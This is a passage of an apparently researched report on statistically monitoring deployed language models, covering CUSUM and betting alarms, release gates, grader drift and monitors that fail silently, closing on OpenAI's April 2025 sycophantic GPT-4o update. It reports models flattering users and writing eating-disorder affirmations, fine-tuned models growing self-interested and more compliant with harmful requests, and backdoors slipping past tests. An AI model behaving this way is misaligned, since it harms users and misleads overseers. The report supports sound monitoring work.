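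A growing reference set also delays detection. Some betting monitors rank each new observation among everything seen so far, so data from after a change gradually join the reference set and start to look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) discusses a version that compares new data with a fixed reference set and adds a penalty for the uncertainty in that set. This version detects shifts in general, so an operator would still have to check whether a shift did any damage.

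### CUSUM charts

Industrial quality control has an older way of forgetting good days. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page, adds up small deviations from a baseline and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k)$$

$x_t$ is today's error rate, $\mu_0$ is the baseline and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when $G_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. Take a baseline of 4.0%, an allowance of 0.5 points and a limit of 3.0:

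| Day | Error rate | Rate minus 4.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.6% | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 5.4% | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 5.3% | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 5.2% | 0.7 | 3.4 |

The alarm comes on day 7. A rule that waited for a single day above 6% would have raised none.

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes, and the operator can only choose the average time before that happens. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), which applies CUSUM to models in mobile networks, proves under its assumptions that this average time grows at least exponentially with the alarm threshold $h$. The delay in detecting a real change grows only about in proportion to $h$, so making false alarms much rarer adds little delay.

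The betting test becomes a CUSUM chart if the gambler's money is topped up to 1 before any bet where it has fallen below 1. An alarm at 20 units guarantees an average of only 20 answers before a false alarm, which is too few to be useful on a busy service. Raising the alarm to 10,000 units guarantees an average of at least 10,000 answers, but at a true rate of 30% it also increases the usual delay before a real alarm from about 20 answers to about 60.

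Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should monitor deployed language models with sequential alarms like these, but reports no experiments. Xie also points out that a chatbot's successive turns depend on each other, while many standard guarantees assume independence. The betting test needs only that the chance of a bad answer, given everything before it, never exceeds the limit. Even that can fail in a conversation, because a user who has just obtained one harmful answer may be quite likely to obtain another, although the overall rate is within the limit. Grading one randomly chosen turn per conversation avoids most of this problem.

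Early results with CUSUM on language models are mixed. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports how rules developed on GPT-4o-mini performed when applied unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM rule caught only 6 of 18 drifting conversations on one model and 1 of 18 on the other. A simpler threshold on a different score caught 11 and 16, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 conversations without drift. The results show that a limit calibrated on one model may not work on another.

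CUSUM has done better within single answers. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a learned version detected hallucinations 11 to 13 tokens after they began, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false alarm rate. These delays count only the hallucinations that were detected.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply betting to a different question: whether a model's behaviour has moved by more than a set amount from a baseline version. They send each prompt to both versions and score both answers for one behaviour, such as toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. A small neural network $\phi$ learns from earlier batches how the two sets of scores differ and bets on the next batch. For a baseline score $b$ and a current score $b'$, the gambler's money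 is multiplied by

$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Dividing by $e^{\varepsilon}$ removes a fraction of the money at every bet, so the money grows only if the difference between the versions is larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon$. This fraction is about 0.4% per prompt when $\varepsilon$ = 0.0038 and about 7% when $\varepsilon$ = 0.076.

In the toxicity experiments, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of 7 or 8 billion weights to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each during the process. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds, to detect more heavily altered versions. When the team compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

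Then they trained Llama 3 on five mixtures of ordinary tasks and tried a range of tolerances. The lowest, 0.0038, was the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test flagged all five models every time. As the tolerance rose towards a model's actual distance from the original, the test flagged that model less often. The most toxic model was one they had trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences. It was more toxic than the deliberately uncensored model they had included for comparison.

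For translation, they set the tolerance to the difference made by adding worked examples to the prompt. The difference between Llama 3 and the multilingual model Aya-23-8B exceeded that tolerance in nearly every run after 100 prompts. Worked examples helped the larger, 70-billion-weight Llama 3 so much that the tolerance rose from 0.0072 to 0.0604, and the test found no significant difference between it and the larger Aya model after 600 prompts. A tolerance based on a prompt change can therefore be strict for one model and very loose for another.

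The test measures distance in either direction, so someone still has to check whether a change is harmful. Aya-23-8B, for example, set off the alarm because it translated better. The tolerance is also hard to interpret, since a distance of 0.0038 doesn't correspond to any particular number of extra toxic answers. In one case study, the estimated distances kept rising as the team added data, and were still rising when it reached the whole data set.

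Richter and colleagues also ran an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeatedly as data accumulated. It raised false alarms in 4 of 72 runs, compared with 1 of 72 for their own test. These counts are too small to show much. Better evidence for sequential testing is that each repeat of an ordinary test adds another chance of a false alarm. Their method needs a large stock of answers from the baseline version, which a customer of a hosted model would have to save in advance.

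The test can miss a change if the score measures the wrong thing. Richter and colleagues say the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only on particular inputs. Kaplan trained two small open models on harmful medical advice and found that both became more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. A single overall score across all his probes would have missed this. In the model that reasons before answering, the answers hardly changed until 90% of the training examples were harmful, but with reasoning switched off they worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. A model that passes the test with reasoning on could therefore exceed the threshold if the operator later turns reasoning off to save money.

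### Rare events

Some failures are so serious that the threshold has to be very low. Suppose a harmful output normally appears in 10 of every 100,000 turns, and the operator wants to know if the rate doubles. In 90,000 turns, the operator would expect 9 such outputs at the old rate and 18 at the doubled rate. If the operator raises an alarm at 15 or more, the Poisson distribution gives a 4.2% chance of a false alarm and a 79% chance of detecting the doubling. So a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs roughly 90,000 labelled turns.

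| What the operator wants to detect | Labelled turns needed |
|---|---|
| 100 → 200 per 100,000 | about 9,000 |
| 10 → 20 per 100,000 | about 90,000 |
| 10 → 15 per 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 → 2 per 100,000 | about 900,000 |

These figures apply when the operator knows the old rate exactly and tests the data only once. If the operator has to estimate the old rate from an equally large sample, detecting the doubling from 10 to 20 takes about 186,000 turns from each period. Turns from the same conversation add less information than turns from separate conversations. With ten turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required sample rises from 90,000 turns to about 171,000.

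Kaplan gives the example of a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. By the same kind of calculation, a study would need about 3,200 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

A product with 10,000 turns a day produces 90,000 in nine days, but if people review only 1% of them, reviewing that many takes 900 days. An automatic grader can label every turn, but it makes mistakes. If it catches every harmful turn but also flags one safe turn in 1,000, it flags about 110 turns per 100,000 at the old rate of harm and 120 after the doubling. Detecting that 9% increase takes about 700,000 graded turns, and only works if the grader's error rate stays constant. Real monitors may be less precise. According to *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms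 from mainstream safety monitors for agents came from safe behaviour. Because the rate of flagged turns includes these false alarms, an operator shouldn't compare it directly with a limit on harm.

Teams can also estimate how likely rare outputs are without waiting for them to occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that a model that seems safe in ordinary testing can still produce harmful outputs at the scale of a public service, because they are too rare to appear in the test. Its method needs fewer samples than brute force and uses a deliberately unsafe model to help find these outputs. It works on a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't measure how often live users will send similar ones.

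### Late and missing labels

The threshold tests assume that someone eventually learns whether each sampled answer was good. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the labels to arrive late and in batches. The false alarm guarantee still holds, but every alarm is delayed by at least as long as the labels are. If a bank learns after two years whether a borrower has repaid, a monitor that relies on repayments will be two years behind. Complaints arrive sooner, but they are a biased sample, because users complain only about the errors they notice.

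Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few true labels with many machine labels in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Suppose an automated grader marks 12% of a large unlabelled sample as wrong. On 100 answers that people have also checked, it marks 13 as wrong and the people mark 10. The grader overstates the error rate by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 3 = 9%. This estimate is unbiased even if the grader is poor, but a poor grader makes it noisier.

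The test used a small language model answering exam-style questions, with one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average risk since the start passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the alarm came at step 450 on average, still 170 steps after the risk passed the limit. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, much higher than the usual 5%.

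Monitoring risk without any true labels is harder. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends risk monitoring to models that keep adapting after release. Zhang and colleagues tested its label-free method on images that grew steadily noisier. It raised no alarm during the experiment, while the combined method raised one about 160 steps after the risk crossed the threshold. They also argue that label-free guarantees rest on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check.

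Machine labels can also drift. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation, guards against unannounced changes to the hosted model it uses as its judge. Each run records the judge's identity and scores, and the system compares them with baselines from two windows of earlier runs. Zhang and colleagues' correction would also account for a change of judge, as long as true labels kept arriving.

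A model can change the outcomes used to measure its accuracy. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* discusses TREWS, a hospital system that warns clinicians about patients at risk of sepsis. The warnings make high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics, and some recover because of the treatment. A monitor that uses only outcomes counts these correct warnings as errors. As clinicians come to trust the system and act on its warnings more often, its measured accuracy could fall even though its predictions are as good as before.

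## Release gates for models: from ease.ml/ci to language-model pipelines

When a company changes its own model or prompt, it can test the change before any user sees it. It has to decide how many test cases the gate needs and what to do with an unclear result. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues worked out answers to both questions for models that sort inputs into categories in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019). To their knowledge, ease.ml/ci was the first continuous integration system for machine learning.

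### Conditions with an error tolerance

A user of ease.ml/ci writes a condition using three quantities: $n$, the accuracy of the new model; $o$, the accuracy of the old one; and $d$, the share of predictions on which they differ. For example:

```
n - o > 0.02 +/- 0.01
d < 0.1 +/- 0.01
```

The first line requires the new model to be at least two points more accurate, and the second lets it change at most 10% of the old model's predictions. The number after "+/-" is the error tolerance $\varepsilon$, how far the measured value may lie from the true one. The user also chooses a failure probability $\delta$, the chance that the measurement is off by more than $\varepsilon$. The system calculates how many labelled examples it needs and then tests every new model that a developer submits.

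The simplest condition concerns one accuracy, such as $n > 0.8$. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of $N$ independent results between 0 and 1 exceeds the true average by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $N$ gives

$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\ln(10{,}000)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 46{,}052$$

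for a one-point tolerance and a failure probability of 0.0001. This is a one-sided check, which guards only against overestimating the accuracy. Guarding against errors in both directions takes about 49,500 labels.

The tolerance affects the number of labels required much more than the failure probability does. Relaxing the tolerance from one point to five cuts the requirement to about 1,840 labels, while making the failure probability ten times larger reduces it by only 11,500 labels. Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. Two seconds may be enough to label the emotion in a short message, but it is not enough to check a paragraph of medical advice.

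### Labelling only the changed predictions

Comparing two models this way needs more labels, because the errors in the two accuracies add up. To know the difference to within one point, the system has to measure each accuracy to within half a point, which takes about 198,000 labels.

Most of those labels are unnecessary, because an example on which both models give the same prediction adds nothing to the difference. The system can find the examples on which they disagree without any labels, and people then label only those. The agreement also reduces the number of examples needed in the first place. If at most a share $p$ of predictions changed, the difference is zero on all the others and therefore varies little, and Bennett's inequality gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's:

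$$N = \frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{p\,h(\varepsilon/p)}, \qquad h(u) = (1+u)\ln(1+u) - u$$

With $p = 0.1$ and the same tolerance and failure probability as before, $N$ is about 21,900. Only a tenth of these examples, 2,188, need labels. Labelling them at five seconds each takes about three hours.

### Using a test set more than once

A team that submits one model a day would like to use the same test set for a month. Hoeffding's bound then depends on what the developers learn from each test:

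| Use of the test set | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| One model | 46,100 |
| 32 models, with results hidden from the developers | 63,400 |
| 32 models, with each pass or fail revealed | 157,000 |

If the results stay hidden, they cannot influence which models the developers submit. The system then only has to divide the failure probability among 32 tests, which replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(32/\delta)$. If the developers see each result, they can use it to choose the next model. Thirty-two pass-or-fail results have $2^{32}$ possible histories, each of which could have led to a different model, and the guarantee has to cover every history.

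Developers keep whatever happens to suit the test examples, which inflates its score. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of 1.34 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would typically score about 2.5 points above its true accuracy. The errors partly overlap because all the prompts are tested on the same questions, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still favours the prompt the team picks.

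Renggli and colleagues offer a compromise in which developers see every result, but the test set is retired as soon as a model passes. Until then the developers have seen only failures, so there is only one possible history of results at each step, and 63,400 labels are enough. The developers can then use the retired set for development. The figure of 2,188 labels has the same problem, because it covers only a single submission. For 32 submissions with revealed results, the calculation gives about 6,800 labels each time.

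The team tried ease.ml/ci on eight successive entries to a 2019 contest in recognising emotions. Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 labelled messages for a two-point tolerance, but the tighter bound needed no more than the 5,509 the organisers published. The seventh model was in place at the end under all three conditions the team tested. The developer would have preferred the eighth, but the seventh had higher test accuracy.

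### Written answers and unclear results

The wording of a language model's answers nearly always changes between versions, so $d$ would be close to 100% and the saving would disappear. The saving remains where the model picks from a list, such as the department that should handle a ticket. For free text, the gate has to grade both versions' answers and look at the grades that changed, as in the paired tests described earlier.

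ease.ml/ci already allowed for unclear results. When a measured value falls within the tolerance of the limit, the condition comes out as "unknown", and a setting chosen in advance turns that into a pass or a fail. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, keeps "inconclusive" as a verdict of its own. The gate passes an agent if the whole 95% confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the required level, and fails it if the whole interval is below. With a required level of 85%:

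| Successful runs | Success rate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78.6–95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.6–94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85.1–93.4% | Pass |

The right response to an inconclusive result is to collect more data under a rule fixed beforehand. Rerunning the test until it passes would eventually let almost anything through.

Collecting more data can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in success rate takes about 100 runs per test scenario. For a complex agent that costs $5 to $15 per run, one check across 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The estimate of 100 runs is about right for comparing an agent with a fixed target of 90%. Comparing two versions whose success rates are both unknown takes about 215 runs of each, by Bhardwaj's formula for that case. Simple agents are far cheaper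 to run. Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each.

### A worked pipeline

Suppose a company runs a support assistant on a hosted model and handles 10,000 requests a day, at a cost of one cent per answer. Grading an answer with a strong model costs about 0.16 cents, the price Li (2026) uses in *Who Drifted*. The pipeline below has five stages. Its thresholds are examples, and a real team would need to derive its own from A/A tests.

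| Stage | Trigger | Data | Statistic and threshold | Response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick suite | Every edit to a prompt, tool or setting | 60 stored cases, one answer each | Number of failures; block at 8 or more | Developer fixes the edit | $0.70 |
| Release suite | Request to release | 500 hidden cases, answered by the old and new versions | 95% interval for the change in score; rule out a loss of 3 points | Pass, block, or add 500 reserve cases | $12, or $23 with the reserve |
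| Canary release | Release suite passed | 500 canary and 500 control answers a day for four days | Difference in flagged answers; one-sided p below 0.0125 on any day | Return canary traffic to the old version | $6 for grading |
| Scheduled probes | Every night, and after any notice from the provider | 100 fixed cases, three answers each | CUSUM of the fall below baseline; limit of 5 standard deviations | Engineer investigates; fallback model if needed | $3.50 a night |
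| Rollback rule | Full release | 500 graded live answers a day | Betting test that more than 6% are bad; alarm at 20 units | Restore the previous prompt | $0.80 a day |

The main logic fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
function compare(old, new, cases, margin = 0.03):
    change = [grade(new, c) - grade(old, c) for c in cases]   # -1, 0 or +1
    half   = 1.96 * stdev(change) / sqrt(count(cases))
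    if mean(change) - half > -margin: return PASS
    if mean(change) + half < -margin: return FAIL
    return INCONCLUSIVE

on edit:
    if failures(new, quick_60) >= 8: block()

on release_request:
    result = compare(live, new, release_500)
    if result == INCONCLUSIVE:
        result = compare(live, new, release_500 + reserve_500)
    if result == PASS: start_canary(new, share = 0.05, days = 4)
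    else:              block_and_ask_a_person()

each day of canary:
    if one_sided_p(canary, control) < 0.0125: rollback()

each night:
    total = max(0, total + baseline - score(live, probes) - 0.5 * sd)
    if total > 5 * sd: call_engineer()

after full_release:
    if betting_test(live_grades, limit = 0.06) >= 20: rollback()
```

The quick suite reliably catches only large faults. If the assistant normally passes 95% of these cases, an edit that doesn't change that rate has a 1% chance of failing 8 or more and being blocked. The suite blocks 93% of edits that lower the rate to 80%, but only about a quarter of those that lower it to 90%.

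The release suite uses pairing to detect smaller changes. Suppose the new prompt makes 20 of the 500 answers newly wrong and 10 newly right. The change is −2.0 points, with an interval from −4.1 to +0.1. Because that interval includes a loss of 3 points, the gate uses the 500 reserve cases. If these add 12 newly wrong answers and 12 newly right ones, the change over all 1,000 cases is −1.0 points, with an interval from −2.4 to +0.4. The prompt now passes because the interval excludes a 3-point loss, but this doesn't show that the new prompt is as good as the old one.

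The 3-point margin is a compromise between sensitivity and cost. If 6% of grades change and the two versions are equally good, 500 cases give a pass about 78% of the time, and using the reserve raises this to about 97%. A 2-point margin would need nearly 1,200 cases for an 80% chance of passing at the first attempt. If the true loss is exactly 3 points, each of the two looks has a 2.5% chance of passing the new version, so the total chance is at most 5%.

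The canary compares versions on real requests, which may differ from those in the suite. If 4% of the control's answers are flagged, four days of data give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 6.1%. The results are tested once a day for four days, with a p-value limit of 0.0125 (0.05 divided by four) each time. The team grades only one answer from each conversation to keep the answers independent.

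The nightly probes are meant to catch changes on the provider's side. With an allowance of half a standard deviation and a limit of five, the CUSUM would raise a false alarm about once every 940 nights, if the nightly scores are independent and roughly normal. It would detect a lasting fall of one standard deviation in about ten nights, and a fall of two standard deviations in about four. The betting test for live answers restarts at each release, so a long good record under the old prompt cannot delay an alarm about the new one. If a person confirms a serious fault, such as an invented refund policy, the company should roll back at once, even if no test has raised an alarm.

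Existing tools cover part of this. According to Bhardwaj, who was presenting a rival tool, the open-source tools promptfoo and DeepEval evaluate individual outputs. Promptfoo uses rules that the team writes, and DeepEval uses metrics such as faithfulness to a source. Bhardwaj found that neither had a formal method for deciding whether one version is worse than another. Both projects may have changed since March 2026, but a team that uses either may need to write its own version of the comparison function.

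A statistical test cannot determine how many failures are acceptable. Bajaj proposes setting a failure budget for each use before anyone chooses a model: at most 1 failure per 1,000 requests for credit decisions or medical triage, 5 for customer service and 20 for internal search, with each critical failure counting as three. Bajaj bases the strictest figure on rules for regulated industries, but the numbers are still judgements.

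Submitting prompts that are known to be bad is one way to test the gate itself. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) did this with 60 support tickets from each of two sets. When key safety instructions were removed from the prompt, the share of answers that followed policy fell by 97 percentage points on one set and 93 on the other, and the gate blocked both versions. It also blocked two versions with subtler changes to how they routed tickets. For one of these, the share fell by only 2 points, or about one ticket in 60. A gate that blocks on differences that small will probably block many harmless edits too.

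### Versions and production failures

Each result in the pipeline needs a record of the prompt, model identifier, sampling settings, test cases, grading instructions and grader, because scores from two runs may not be comparable if any of these differs. When the team adds cases to a suite, it also has to run the old version of the assistant on them, because harder cases lower the score even if the assistant is unchanged.

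A test set can keep growing after a system goes live. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix system that writes short reasons for recommending a film or series. A grader checks each one before members can see it. Netflix began its online experiments with a test set of about 900 human-labelled explanations and added about 300 a week, with extra weight on new titles. Failures made up about 54% of the original set, far more than in live output. This gives the team enough bad examples to test the grader, but the set doesn't show how often live explanations fail.

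A support company faces the same trade-off when it turns complaints into test cases. The cases help prevent the same problems from recurring, but they make the test suite harder and less like ordinary traffic. It makes sense to keep them separate from a random sample of requests and to report a score for each set.

The original failure can be hard to reproduce. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, the faulty version will pass a single-run test 90% of the time, and a developer may credit a fix that did nothing. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. *Chronicle* (2026) avoids this by replaying the recorded run. The developer chooses which steps run new code, and the tool supplies the recorded results for the others. On six recorded failures, a full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions without calling a model. The tests caught every unfixed failure and accepted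 the fixes. Because the recorded replies never change, replay is a good way to test the code around a model, but it can't show whether a new model would make the original mistake.

Tests built from past failures are much better at catching repeats than new problems. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, examined 15 incidents in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The system's automated checks had prevented none of them. After Wu added checks based on the incidents, the system could block 87% of them from recurring.

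### Graders that change

All five stages depend on a grader. Regrading stored answers reveals an update to the grader, as described earlier, but the team needs human labels to tell which version is closer to human judgement.

Li keeps a fixed set of human-labelled answers, called anchors, and sends them to the grader at regular intervals among the live ones. A change in the product cannot affect the anchors, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human ones changes, the grader must have changed. Two betting tests run side by side, one on the live scores and one on the anchor gap. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the live test does, or shortly after, the system attributes the change to the grader.

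In Li's experiments, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader set off the anchor alarm in all 60 runs, and the system never attributed the change to the product. A stricter grading prompt was harder to attribute because it also lowered the live scores, and the system identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. To identify the grader, the system needs evidence to build up faster from the anchors than from the live scores, so a team has to pay to grade the anchors often. For comparison, Li ran an ordinary significance test on a moving window of anchor scores after each new score. That test raised an alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

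A new version of a grader may be harsher or more lenient than the old one, or it may give nearly everything the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions of three open models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different and relevant justification for each. Its average score moved by less than half a standard deviation, so a dashboard showing only averages would have hidden most of the damage. The same Mistral model could still distinguish good from bad in a test on code reviews, so a grader that works for one task needs a separate check for another.

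Zhang and Yang propose spending about 200 grading calls on labelled examples before switching to a new grader. The check asks three questions in order:

1. Does the grader still distinguish good work from bad? If more than half the scores are identical, or good and bad examples score nearly the same, the team should not use it.
2. Has the ranking changed by more than repeated runs of one version would explain? If so, the team should rescore old results with the new grader or keep the old one.
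3. Have the scores mainly moved up or down, so that many answers now fall on the other side of the pass mark? If so, the team can adjust the scale.

They set the numerical thresholds after seeing some of their data, then applied the same thresholds to two more pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. The two disagreed about whether a proposal passed in 12.5% of 48 labelled examples, but in 33% of a larger set. Adjusting the scale reduced the 33% to 19%. The small check correctly identified the kind of change but greatly understated its size.

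An unchanged grader can also come to agree less with people because users, company policies or the mix of cases have changed, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. A fixed set of anchors wouldn't reveal it, since the anchors don't change either. Netflix's weekly sample of new explanations is designed to detect it. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority decides the correct label. The grader's rate of agreement with those labels must be no more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. If three raters agree with the majority label 94%, 90% and 86% of the time, the standard deviation is 4 points and the grader needs at least 82%. If they agree 91%, 90% and 89% of the time, it needs at least 88%.

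The moving limit keeps hard cases from counting against the grader, but careless rating would also make the limit easier to meet. During a five-week trial with tens of millions of members, Netflix's grader stayed above the limit every week, so the automatic retuning process never ran. Kong and colleagues have tested that process only offline. A person has to approve any new grading instructions, and the company keeps the old ones for rollback. The raters also found faults that the agreement scores did not reveal. For example, some explanations met every requirement but were still confusing, so the writing team revised the guidelines for both the raters and the grader.

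### Monitors that fail silently

A broken monitor often looks the same as a working one that has found no problems. Wu found that 67 checks in the personal assistant had been running empty commands for months, so they tested nothing and never failed. In another incident, an invalid character in a text file stopped the monitoring script for seven days.

The assistant could also turn an error into a convincing answer. In one case, a logging fault put an error page into the material for a daily digest. Every automated test passed, even though the language model had treated the error page as news and written an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

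People reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures that Wu studied. Wu included an incident only if every automated indicator had stayed normal for a time, so this figure doesn't show that people are generally better monitors. It also comes from one system with one owner, who classified the incidents with the help of Claude. Still, the study shows that a system can pass 4,286 tests while producing faulty output for weeks.

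Larger systems have similar faults. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a service that supplied customer profiles to an automated approval system. When the service began to time out, the system filled in stored or default values, in the correct format but with important fields missing. Wrong approvals rose for one group of requests, but no errors appeared in the logs. Engineers could find the cause only by comparing the delays with the decisions. *FailureAtlas* (2026) classifies such failures as silent because every health check still passes. Arnob points out that a monitor that counts only errors will also miss refusals by Anthropic's safety classifiers, because the customer's program receives a normal response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping.

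Disabling a check on purpose shows whether it catches the failure it was written for. In a follow-up study, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), Wu built an automated reader for the assistant's output. Five fixed rules detect signs of past failures, such as error codes in a news digest. If a rule finds something, a language model examines the text, and the system discards the model's verdict unless it quotes evidence that appears in the text. Wu switched off each rule in turn and confirmed that the past failure it was meant to catch then got through.

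In an offline test, the reader caught all six known failures and raised no false alarms on four clean texts, but it missed all four failures of a new kind. It could not detect 16 of the 24 incidents in the full collection because they left no trace in the text users saw. The reader itself also failed silently ten times during development. In one case, Wu had switched it from observing to enforcing, but its connection to the alert system did nothing.

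Wu first ran the reader in shadow mode, in which it recorded verdicts without affecting anything. The first live run produced a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed, and the next 26 days were clean. Wu had written down the criteria for enforcing the reader's verdicts before looking at the shadow results. In the first 12 days of enforcement, the reader raised no alarms. Wu reports its live precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as undefined, because zero alarms could mean that nothing went wrong or that the reader failed to detect a problem.

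The support company can reduce this uncertainty with little effort. Once a week, it can send a known bad prompt through the release suite and add a few known bad answers to the stream being graded. If no alarm follows, the monitor is broken. The company can also set an alert on the number of answers graded each day, since a monitor that has stopped working will usually grade no answers and so report no failures.

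## GPT-4o in April 2025: a flattering update that passed its release checks

A release gate can block only the faults that its tests measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after it had done well on nearly every check the company ran. Users complained almost at once that it flattered them absurdly. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

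Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their real interests. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) warned that it can reinforce mistaken beliefs about health and money.

OpenAI explained the episode first in the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then, on 2 May, in the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It mostly agrees with OpenAI's account but differs on how clear the warnings were.

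### Rollout and rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday had decided that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier version first. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised that paying users would get it later on Tuesday.

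The new system prompt was only a stopgap. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's public report on testing its next main model, states that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than further training does.

The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI replaced the April version, which employees called HH, with the one from late March, called GG. Altman posted that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG therefore had the same fault, probably in a milder form, so comparing HH only with GG would have understated the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

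### Four checks and their results

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Stored tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Expert testing | Long conversations with staff who know OpenAI's behaviour rules well | Some testers felt that something was off |
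| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Users preferred it and came back more often |

A sycophantic model could pass these checks because none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged the behaviour, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations mostly covered users trying to extract something dangerous from the model, whereas sycophancy put the user at risk.

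A test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. In a simple version, the tester asks the model each factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong opinion, and counts how often the answer changes to match the opinion. Detecting praise for bad work requires another test, in which a grader compares the model's assessment of a weak essay or business plan with an expert's. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote that the company definitely should have had tests for sycophancy, and asked what they would have shown.

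OpenAI's monitoring of live conversations had a similar gap. Its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. In March, before HH was released, Altman and other leaders were receiving emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases are evidence of what OpenAI was not measuring in the months around HH's release. They don't measure the harm done by HH itself, which was live for only a few days.

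### Why users approved of it

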